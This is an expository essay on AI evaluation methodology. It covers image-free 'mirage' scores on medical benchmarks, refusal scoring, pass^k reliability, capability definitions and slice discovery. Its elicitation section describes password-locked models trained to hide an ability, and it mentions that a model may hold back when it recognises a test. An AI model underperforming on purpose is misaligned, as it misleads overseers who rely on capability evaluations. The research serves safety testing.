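| Memorised items | Write new items in the same style | Only the old items stay above chance |

The sources can mix, so a partial drop is the most likely result. An item can also fit two rows. For example, a model that picks the right disease from a bare list may have noticed a cue or remembered the list.

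Sound reasoning can hardly explain the results on the 175 questions if the published examples are typical, because those examples give no case history, only "What is the diagnosis?" and five diseases. The 2025 team then altered the answer options and measured the following percentages of correct answers.

| Model | No image, options reordered | No image, four new wrong options | Image, options reordered | Image, four new wrong options |
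|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 70.9 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1 | 17.1 | 70.3 | 92.6 |
| o3 | 31.4 | 20.0 | 64.0 | 89.1 |
| o4-mini | 33.7 | 17.1 | 55.4 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 2.3 | 46.9 | 84.0 |

Reordering the options lowered three of the four higher scores without images by 4 to 6 points, and all four stayed well above 20%. Most of the advantage therefore doesn't come from the position of the answer. (The published examples list the diseases alphabetically, which would leave little room for a positional habit anyway.)

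Replacing all four wrong options removed the advantage completely. This rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which a model has memorised only that dermatomyositis was once a quiz answer, because such a model could still pick that disease from a new list. But the result fits the other explanations about equally well. The old wrong options may have been rarer diseases than the right one, or they may have differed from it in some way that a reader of many quizzes would notice. The model could also have memorised the whole list of five options, which no longer matched after the replacement.

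With images, the same replacement raised every score by at least 24 points. The team took this as a sign that models rely more on the image once textual cues weaken. It seems at least as plausible that the new wrong options were easier to rule out by looking at the picture, because the original ones were probably chosen to resemble it.

The team also replaced one wrong option with the word "unknown". Accuracy without images rose by 5 to 9 points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, and fell by 3 points for o3. A rise of this size can occur without a hidden cue, because a model that never picks "unknown" is choosing among four diseases instead of five, which raises the expected score from random guessing from 20% to 25%.

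Asadi and colleagues come closer to isolating the cues. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA collection, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it beat the leading multimodal models of the time, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its developers had released it about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so it is unlikely to have already memorised the test questions. It must have learned base rates and writing habits from the training questions, much as the hypothesis-only classifiers did. A model can therefore score well on ReXVQA without seeing the X-rays, but this doesn't show that the multimodal models got their scores in the same way.

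It is hard to rule out that commercial models have memorised test questions. The radiology study found some of its public questions online, word for word or nearly so. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared exam dates with the models' reported training cut-offs and found no sign of a substantial effect from direct exposure to the questions. The models could still have seen paraphrases in study materials.

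Changing the correct option is another way to test whether a model relies on recognising it. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the right answer with "none of the other answers". Accuracy dropped sharply, in some cases by more than a third. A model that had learned to recognise the right option would do worse, but so might one that reasons well, because rejecting four diseases outright is harder than choosing the most likely of five. The experiment therefore needs a comparison with doctors who answer both versions.

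### Why a refusal is not a wrong answer

GPT-4o's behaviour without images was close to ideal. It scored 3.4% on the 175 questions, far below the 20% that guessing would give, because it mostly refused to answer and the scoring counted each refusal as an error. In one case it asked the user to describe the image. On the JAMA questions, where the text was often enough, it lost only one point.

Counting refusals as errors can reverse a conclusion. The team combined its tests into a robustness score, and two of the components treat refusals in opposite ways. The first measures how much accuracy drops when the JAMA and NEJM images are removed. On a scale where 0 is best, GPT-4o scores 0.12 and GPT-5 scores 0.07, so GPT-4o looks more fragile. The second measures accuracy above 20% on the 175 questions without images, and GPT-4o scores a perfect 0 while GPT-5 scores 0.22.

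A tester should instead report refusals, right answers and wrong answers separately. Suppose a model refuses 150 of the 175 questions and gets 5 of the other 25 right. Its overall score is 2.9%, lower than guessing would give, because it refused 86% of the questions. On the questions it answered, it was right 20% of the time, the same as a guesser.

Whether a refusal is useful depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester checking whether a benchmark's questions can be answered without the missing information needs an answer to every question, because a refusal provides no evidence either way. But the model must be free to say that information is missing if the tester wants to know whether it notices. The prompts in several of the mirage-score tests included the instruction that the model "MUST select exactly one answer". High scores under that instruction are evidence about the benchmarks,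 but it would be unfair to fault the models for answering as instructed.

The prompt's wording matters even when the model has to answer. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with two prompts that lacked the image. The first didn't mention the omission, while the second said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, it was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects and higher in 5.

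They suggest that the model works in a different mode when it assumes an image is there, but this is only one possible explanation because the prompts differ in several ways at once. Whatever the reason, benchmark designers often use the second kind of prompt to find questions that don't need the image, and they will miss some of those questions.

### Pictures that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models with no image and no instruction to choose an option. In more than 60% of cases on average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants answered as if they could see an image. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

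GPT-5 judged the replies, and any reply that mentioned neither a missing image nor uncertainty counted as a mirage. The exact rates therefore depend on that judge, though the general finding probably doesn't, because replies like the two about the slide leave little to interpret. When the researchers added an instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data", most models' mirage rates rose to 90–100%.

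Diagnosing from a missing image is a fault in the models, whether or not the benchmarks are sound. An upload can fail without the user noticing. Asadi and colleagues imitated this by telling Gemini 3 Pro that a message had one attachment when it had none, and asking for a diagnosis. Across 200 attempts for each of five kinds of medical image, it named diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Melanoma and a severe type of heart attack were among the common answers. All of these models have since been replaced, and the results don't show how often their late-2026 successors make the same mistake.

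### Repairing the benchmark

The above-chance scores are mainly the fault of the benchmarks, so an obvious fix is to remove the questions that models can answer without the images. MMMU-Pro already excludes questions that text-only models could answer, yet the three models that Asadi and colleagues tested still answered 45% to 50% of its questions correctly without images.

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. It left only 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images. But it also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), even if the benchmark had no faults. The 77% of questions that the filter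 removed is therefore not an estimate of how many were bad.

The filter also biases the remaining questions. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on all of MicroVQA but 15.4% on those that remained, below the 20% expected from guessing. All three models got these questions wrong without the image, so the text of many of them suggests a wrong answer. A model that sensibly combines text and image will do badly on those. Asadi and colleagues warn that the new scores are not absolute measures and allow comparisons only among the models used for filtering.

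### Whether the model uses an image when it has one

A model may use the image even when it could answer from the text alone. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each model's answers with and without the image and labels those that seem not to depend on it. It treats this label only as a behavioural proxy, because an answer alone doesn't show what the model relied on. The paper then tests whether the label can be recovered from the model's internal representations.

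Another approach is to keep the image and vary the text. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) did this with 1,014 medical cases and four models, including GPT-4, all now out of date. The models were more accurate when they received more informative text, but people did not interpret the images more accurately with the text.

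Both this result and the mirage scores suggest that text accounts for much of the models' accuracy. A model that uses a patient's history well may help with diagnosis in a clinic, where that history is also available, but accuracy that depends on the habits of people who write quiz questions will disappear there.

The most direct check is to swap the image for one that makes a different option correct, which turns the question into a contrast set. The 2025 team did this with NEJM questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3's from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. The team concluded that the stronger models relied on learned associations between images and answers.

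If so, the models should often have repeated the old answer, but the scores alone cannot show whether they did. The team published the answers of five models to nine swapped images. Of these 45 answers, 18 were right, 12 repeated the old answer and 15 named some other disease. If the 27 errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong options, about 7 would have repeated the old answer, so the models may be somewhat biased towards it. The other 15 errors need another explanation, and the replacement images may be part of the reason. The team found these images through an image search and checked them by hand, but all five models diagnosed Paget disease from the picture meant to show a cerebral aneurysm. Doctors' answers to the swapped questions would show how many of the new images were harder to read.

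## Stress tests and capability tests

GPT-5 scored 51.7% on the questions with swapped images. A model could get that score by reading about half of the pictures correctly every time and being unable to read the rest, or by being able to read all of them but getting each one wrong on about half of its attempts. Developers would try to fix these problems in different ways, but they cannot distinguish them from a single answer to each question.

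The first model lacks a capability, which is something a model can do under suitable conditions, though not necessarily every time. The second lacks reliability, which is how consistently a model succeeds across repeated attempts and small variations of a task. A capability test measures whether a model can succeed under good conditions, while a stress test varies the conditions to find failures.

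In CheckList, "capability" instead means a skill that a task requires, such as handling negation. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) defines a capability in this sense as a detailed specification of expected behaviour, and uses failure rates to measure how far a model meets it. A sentiment model that fails half of the negation tests still has a "negation" row in its CheckList grid, because the rows list what the model should be able to do.

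### At least once and every time

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Testers summarise repeated attempts with two scores. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

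pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

For a model that succeeds 95% of the time, pass@4 is above 99.99% and pass^4 is about 81%.

*τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) tests a language model serving simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. It introduced pass^k, which measures how often the model succeeds in all k attempts at a task. Programmers already used pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts, for generated code, where automatic checks can pick out the attempt that works. In customer service, a customer whose flight the model has wrongly cancelled isn't helped by another attempt that would have gone well.

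Both scores are averages over tasks, so they also depend on how a model's failures are spread. The table applies them to the two models from the opening example, with scores rounded to 52%.

| | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 52% of questions, never on the rest | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Right 52% of the time on every question | 52% | 95% | 7% |

To estimate these scores, a tester can make n attempts at a task, count the c successes, and ask what would happen with k of the attempts picked at random. The share of possible picks that contain only successes is

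C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 5 successes in 6 attempts, there are 15 ways to choose four attempts, and 5 of them avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 1/3. Simply raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

A model can also get a high pass@k by guessing. Random guessing gives a pass@4 of 94% on yes-or-no questions and 59% on questions with five options. A high score is good evidence of a capability only if the right answer is hard to guess, as when the task is to write a working program.

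*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of customer-service test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the success rate on one attempt. For a task picked at random, this ratio is the chance that two more attempts succeed, given that the first did. Because the ratio measures consistency rather than overall quality, a model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others gets a perfect 1.

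Pass^k also depends on what changes between attempts. A model set to always choose its most probable next word will usually repeat its answer exactly, so its pass^k equals its score on one attempt, but it may still fail when someone rephrases the question. In τ-bench, the task stays the same, but a second language model plays the customer, so the wording of the conversation varies by chance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency between runs and robustness to changed conditions as separate parts of reliability, and finds that a more capable model is not necessarily more reliable.

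### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test that combines repeated attempts with deliberate variations. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people should find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model gets credit for a family on the main score only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers.

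Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but on average they passed 85.8% of families under the strict rule. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. The weakest passed 18.6% of families.

The strict scores are lower than the single-attempt scores but higher than independent errors would produce. GPT-6.2 Astra is right on 97.8% of single attempts, so with independent errors it would get all 16 answers in a set right 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must cluster. It made about 0.35 errors per 16 answers (16 × 2.2%), and only 7.6% of sets contained any error, so a set with an error contained between four and five on average. With independent errors, the average would have been 1.2. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from a small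 number of families that are difficult for the model, which is closer to systematic failure than to random slips.

Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail these tasks because they lack the capability or because they use it inconsistently. The top five models all scored 100% on the lenient version of the family score, which requires only one success. This supports the second explanation, but some of the successes could be luck. A model that guesses between three plausible numbers of mugs has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

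Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the main types as misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), so the error rate on prompts with images must be at least about twice the rate on the others. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. If the models saw the images well and were merely careless, more reasoning should have helped more, so part of the problem is probably weak perception.

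#### Questions that some model had already failed

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if it produced at least one error when five earlier models attempted it four times each. They also wanted each failure to have "shock value", meaning it would look absurd in a model that can do advanced mathematics. The score therefore does not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. A question that each of the five models gets wrong 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing an error in 20 attempts, while one with a 1% error rate has an 18% chance. The filter removes most of the questions that models answer reliably, which widens the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time.

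The choice of the five models may also affect the ranking, because two came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, the test will contain more questions that expose weaknesses in Google's and Anthropic's models than in OpenAI's. Two OpenAI models had the best single-attempt scores. They may be better models, but using equal numbers of models from each company to build the test would have made the comparison fairer.

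If a developer claims that a model always answers a certain kind of question correctly, failures on selected questions of that kind refute the claim just as well as failures on random ones. However, failures on selected questions cannot be used to estimate how often the model fails in everyday use.

The results do not show that the best models are less reliable than people, because nobody seems to have asked people for 16 right answers per family. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt. The leading models scored higher than that on a single attempt, though their scores covered the variants as well as the originals. Rojas points out that the results still matter for long automated jobs. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes,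 a job of 23 steps will fail more often than it succeeds.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence (what someone knows) from performance (what they show on a given occasion). A child may know the answer to 7 × 8 but say nothing because a stranger is asking. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that research comparing people with machines has neglected this distinction. A machine may fail a test because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because a superficial constraint prevents it from demonstrating knowledge it has.

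Firestone's remedy is a "species-fair" comparison, which equalises such constraints. A tester can impose the machine's limits on people, for example by making them choose from the same fixed list of labels. The tester can also impose human limits on the machine, or adapt the task to each.

Lampinen applied a similar idea to language models in 2022. Earlier researchers had found that models handled nested sentences worse than people did. In "The keys that the man near the doors holds are old", for instance, "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys", although other nouns come between them. But the people in those studies received instructions and practice, while the models received only the test sentences. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with much less content than the human training, they did better than the people had. He also reanalysed the human data and found that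 people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they began the experiment.

The earlier comparison was thus between trained people and untrained models. Its result was accurate for models used without a prompt of this kind, but it did not show that models were unable to handle the sentences.

Someone determined to credit a model with competence can also use this distinction to excuse any failure, by blaming the prompt, the format or the picture size. Such an excuse can be tested if it is based on a specific constraint that the tester can remove. For example, if a model misreads the neon sign in one of DeepMind's pictures, its defender might say that the software shrinks the picture until the letters blur. The tester can then enlarge the sign and ask again, and if the model still fails, that explanation is wrong.

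A valid excuse for a failure matters only when judging the model's competence. A user who uploads the original picture still gets a wrong answer, so a stress test should record the failure.

### What it means to have a capability

It is hard to test whether a model has a capability without first defining what a capability is. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on philosophical work about human abilities. They propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. In this sense, a sleeping pianist can still play the piano, because she would succeed if she woke up and tried.

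It is hard to tell whether a model "tried", because nobody can observe its intentions. One possible stand-in is whether its output at least attempts the task, which GPT-4o's refusals on the questions without images did not.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer a more practical definition in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. Asking a model to act as a professional translator from French is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

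Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, discuss two further conceptions. One ties the capability to a stated set of inputs A. If g is the function that the model should carry out, such as addition, then model f has the capability over A if

f(x) ≈ g(x) for all x in A.

Under the other definition, a model has the capability if any circuit in its network can perform the computation, even if that circuit is never active.

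These accounts can disagree about a model that fails until someone rewords the prompt.

| Account | The model has the capability if ... | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated inputs | it gives the right outputs throughout a set A | Yes if A contains only the new wording, no if A includes the old |
| Reasonable prompt | some prompt brings it out without supplying it | Yes, if the new wording gives nothing essential away |
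| Success if it tried | it would reliably succeed if it tried | Yes, if the old wording had kept it from trying |
| Internal circuit | some part of the network can do the computation | Probably, but only a look inside can confirm it |

All four require more than one lucky success. Harding and Sharadin include the word "reliably" in their definition, so a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten even under ideal conditions lacks the capability in their sense, although its pass@50 would be above 99%. Whether low reliability matters depends on the use. For example, an attacker looking for a weakness in a bank's software needs only one success if they can check each attempt.

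### Rewording the question

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 is a good test of these accounts. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most language models of the time recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five were right on repeated attempts.

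Suppose a model answers "walk", and a tester then finds a wording that gets it to answer "drive". If the new wording adds that the car must be at the car wash, the tester has supplied the step the model missed, so by Greenblatt and colleagues' standard the prompt resembles the dictionary.

Another new wording might put the car wash 5 kilometres away. Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven models preferred walking at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Six wrongly preferred walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In all seven, the preference for walking declined with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. The six models gave the right answer at 5 kilometres, but largely because that is a long way to walk.

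General advice, such as telling the model to check what each option requires, seems fairer because it mentions neither the car nor the distance. But it could make a model more cautious without making it better at noticing when caution is needed. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. The table shows how often some of the ten models, and the people who checked the scenarios, chose the option that the requirement calls for.

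| | Requirement present | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

(Li and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding. The people's scores are somewhat flattering, because the same ratings decided which scenarios to keep.)

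Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question correctly when the hidden requirement applied, but it also chose the cautious option in nearly a fifth of the cases where there was no reason to. When models are ranked by the difference between these two rates, it falls from first to fourth. It would have scored full marks for noticing hidden requirements on a test made up only of car-wash questions.

The pairs also reveal weak prompting fixes. One prompt had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on an earlier set of questions with hidden requirements. But on the new pairs, the difference between the two columns fell slightly with the same prompt, by 4 points. Li and colleagues planned 12 such comparisons in advance, testing three prompts on four models, and the prompt helped in only one of them. Newer models have since replaced these four and may well pass the original question, if only because it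 was so widely shared.

A rewording is thus good evidence of a capability if it gives away no essential information and the model then gets both members of such pairs right. The tester also has to confirm the success on fresh questions. For example, a model that guesses on ten two-option questions has only about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right with any one prompt. If the guesses are independent, a tester who tries 20 prompts and reports the best one has about a 19% chance of seeing such a score.

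If a rewording works, a developer can build it into the product. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) presents IRMA, a system of several cooperating models that does this for the customer-service tasks in τ-bench. Users then interact with the combined system, so a stress test should cover the component that rewords their messages as well as the model that answers them.

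### Elicitation and its false negatives

Trying different wordings is one form of elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. Developers depend on elicitation when they test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a weapon. A low score on these tests is reassuring, but it is misleading if the tester failed to find the right prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a 2022 finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. A tester who used such a description would have underestimated those models.

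A tester who gets a low score from an ordinary model doesn't know whether the ability is missing or the elicitation was poor. Laboratories solve a similar problem by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and checking that their test detects it. Greenblatt and colleagues did something comparable by training models to have a known, deliberately hidden ability.

They began with a model of about 7 billion parameters that was fairly good at a task, and a weaker one. They then trained the stronger model on two kinds of example:

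- a prompt with a password before and after it, followed by a good answer;
- a prompt without the password, followed by an answer from the weaker model.

The result is a password-locked model. It performs well if the prompt contains the password and otherwise imitates the weaker model. An elicitation method that doesn't use the password should bring the score up to the level that the password gives. One can express its success as

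recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a locked model solves 10% of programming problems without the password and 60% with it, the hidden ability is 50 percentage points. A method that raises the score to 55% without the password has recovered 45 of those points, or 90%. A test using ordinary prompting would have measured only the 10%.

#### Training on good answers

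The first method was to fine-tune the locked model on good answers to a few problems. For programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 answers were not much better than four. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole program or proof carries more information than an answer letter and is harder to memorise.

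Answers from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, worked less well. The locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real safety evaluations. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in biology and computer security by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 was much better than the earlier model, this training might not have revealed its full ability.

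Fine-tuning on one locked subject usually unlocked the others too. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the rest, and the effect often carried over even between subjects locked with different passwords. However, training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked ones. A tester who trains a model only on harmless chemistry questions might therefore fail to bring out a hidden ability to answer dangerous ones.

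#### Rewarding good attempts

For some tasks, nobody can write good answers, but a checker can recognise them. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this situation by having the locked model attempt problems and using reinforcement learning to make its successful attempts more likely. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors.

The method did worse in mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at it. The method is least dependable when a model hides an ability most completely, because a model that almost never produces a right answer gives the training almost nothing to reward. A locked model that is right once in 1,000 attempts has about a 47% chance of producing a right answer in 640 attempts, while one that is right once in 100 will almost certainly produce one.

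#### How far the result carries over

Greenblatt and colleagues added the lock by fine-tuning, so it may have been shallow enough that any further training would disturb it. Some evidence supports this. Training locked models on the weaker model's answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks, although it should not have helped.

To check this, they trained very small networks on an artificial task, with the lock present from the start. These networks needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks locked later, but the total was still small. This result makes the simplest version of the objection less likely to be right, though a network with 18 million parameters is a poor stand-in for a leading model of 2026.

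An ability that is naturally hidden may also be harder to bring out, because nobody has trained the model to show it on cue. Greenblatt and colleagues did not study developers who deliberately build models to resist fine-tuning. Nor do the experiments measure what a model could do with a web browser, other software or extensive new training. (A model may also hold back because it recognises that it is being tested.)

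Recovery after fine-tuning is harder to interpret in an ordinary model, because nobody knows beforehand whether the model has the ability. If its score jumps after a few examples, a tester has to check that it didn't learn a shortcut from them, as may have happened with the examples from the number test.

### What a pass and a fail support

A capability test is more informative when the model passes, because a capability claim says that the model succeeds under some suitable conditions, and one good demonstration can establish that. Failure is more informative in a stress test, which checks a claim of reliability across a whole range of conditions. One clear counterexample can refute such a claim if it allows no exceptions.

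| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model can do the task, at least under these conditions | Either the model cannot do it or the tester did not bring it out |
| Stress test | The expectation held on the inputs tried | The expectation is false, though the model may still have the capability |

Even if the tests are valid, a failed capability test and a passed stress test are weaker evidence than the opposite results. A failed capability test is more convincing if the same elicitation method recovers hidden abilities from password-locked models of similar size on similar tasks. More attempts make a passed stress test more convincing. If a model makes no errors in n independent attempts, its true error rate is very probably below about 3/n, so 300 attempts without an error support a claim of 99% reliability, and a claim of 99.9% needs about 3,000. These figures apply only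 to the mix of conditions the tester sampled from.

Many disputed conclusions come from treating evidence about reliability as evidence about capability, or the reverse. For example, Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a conclusion about capability from the falling scores on GSM-Symbolic, which are evidence about reliability. To support it, they would also have had to show that the models still failed with clear wording, several attempts and help with the calculations. The opposite mistake is to infer from a model's success on very hard mathematics that it can be trusted to count objects.

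## Searching for failures nobody suspected

Most of the tests described so far began with someone's idea of what might go wrong, such as a shortcut, a group of patients or a change of wording. Testers using this approach discover that a model miscounts objects only if they think to test counting. Search methods use a program to look for failures in existing data or in new inputs that it generates. People still decide where the program looks and what counts as a failure.

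### Grouping a model's errors

The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains did so by reading through a model's mistakes. Slice discovery automates that reading. The program receives a trained model and labelled examples, with no record of groups such as "has a drain", and returns groups on which the model seems to do badly. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) do this in three steps:

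1. **Embed.** A network such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. It does the same for phrases, which makes images and phrases comparable.
2. **Slice.** A clustering program sorts the images into groups that look alike and on which the model makes the same kind of error.
3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the whole class, and picks the best-matching phrase from a list of thousands.

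The second step fits a statistical model in which the likelihood of an example with embedding z, correct label y and prediction ŷ is

Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(z | Sⱼ) × P(y | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷ | Sⱼ)^γ,

where Sⱼ means that the example belongs to group j. With a large γ, the groups share a type of error even if the images look different. With a small γ, the images look alike even if the model gets many of them right.

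Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases that they built to contain at least one known bad slice. Domino found 36% of these slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On natural images, its top-ranked phrase named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. Because Domino missed almost two-thirds of the known slices, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no systematic failures.

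Counting a method's false alarms is harder. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) points out that this requires knowing every true failure, because a discovery missing from an incomplete list may still be real. Eyuboglu and colleagues partly avoided the problem by also simulating models whose other errors were random.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the groups lead people to correct conclusions. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs from Domino, from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and from a random selection of the model's errors. The students described where the model failed. The researchers then found photographs that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage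 points below its accuracy for that type of object. Of the descriptions based on Domino, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was clearly more than chance.

Descriptions that fitted the group well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two programs. Suppose, for example, that a model misses 30% of trains in any weather, and that the data include 100 trains in snow. A program that looks for errors may return 20 snowy trains, 18 of which the model missed. "The model fails in snow" fits these photographs well, but the model does no worse in snow than in other weather. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses, and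 tests each one on all the examples that fit its description.

### How many discoveries are false

Even a complete slice can look bad by chance. Suppose a model's true error rate is the same on 1,000 slices, and a tester checks at the 5% significance level whether each is worse than average. The tester will wrongly flag about 50 of them.

A developer who has to investigate the flagged slices needs to know how many of them are false. If R is the number of flagged slices and V the number flagged wrongly, the false discovery rate, as *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) defines it, is

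E[V / max(R, 1)].

The table shows an example in which 40 of the 1,000 slices really are worse and the test detects 80% of such slices.

| | Really worse | No worse | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All slices | 40 | 960 | – |
| Flagged in the search | 32 | 48 | 60% |
| Flagged again on fresh data | about 26 | about 2 | about 9% |

Fresh data also correct the estimate of how large the failure is. If the true error rate is 10% on each of 1,000 separate slices of 40 images, the worst-looking slice will typically show an error rate of about 28%. The same slice would probably have an error rate near 10% on new images.

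*SubROC* (2025) builds this check into the search by setting aside part of the data beforehand. It compares each discovered slice with 1,000 random subsets of the reserved data that have the same size and balance of classes, then adjusts for the number of slices tested. *GH-ESD* (2025) guards against sloppy grouping, which can also produce a high error rate. It keeps a description of a possible weakness, such as "small, partly hidden objects", only if errors become more common as images fit that description better.

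### Letting a language model choose the slices

A tester can also reduce false alarms by testing fewer slices. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% for 10 slices and 0.005% for 1,000. At the stricter threshold, the tester needs nearly twice as many examples per slice to detect the same difference equally often.

In *Context-Aware Testing*, Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024) use a language model to choose which slices to test. Their system, SMART, works on tabular data. GPT-4 reads a description of the data, proposes slices where the tested model may fail, and gives a reason for each. GPT-4 then turns each proposal into a condition on the columns, and a program compares the model's accuracy on that slice with its average accuracy. Finally, the system writes a report.

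On one medical data set, GPT-4 suggested that predictions might be less accurate for older patients because their health is more complex. Accuracy for patients aged 72 and over differed from the average by 19 percentage points. GPT-4 also suggested that predictions might be less accurate for patients with several illnesses, but the difference was only 3 points, which could easily be due to chance, so the system rejected the idea.

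On prostate cancer records, accuracy on SMART's top slice differed from accuracy on the remaining patients by 37 points, but by only 17 points when the researchers left out the check on data. The best method that searched the data without a language model found a difference of 26 points. In a simulation where the researchers damaged a model's predictions for three of five groups, SMART missed 38% of the damaged groups and the other methods missed 68% to 92%.

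The simulation probably overstates how well SMART works, because its columns were gender, race, age, income and education, which a language model would readily suggest. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that SMART needs meaningful column names. SMART could easily miss a failure on an obscure combination of blood values, whereas an exhaustive search might find it among many false alarms.

### Machine-written tests with a human guide

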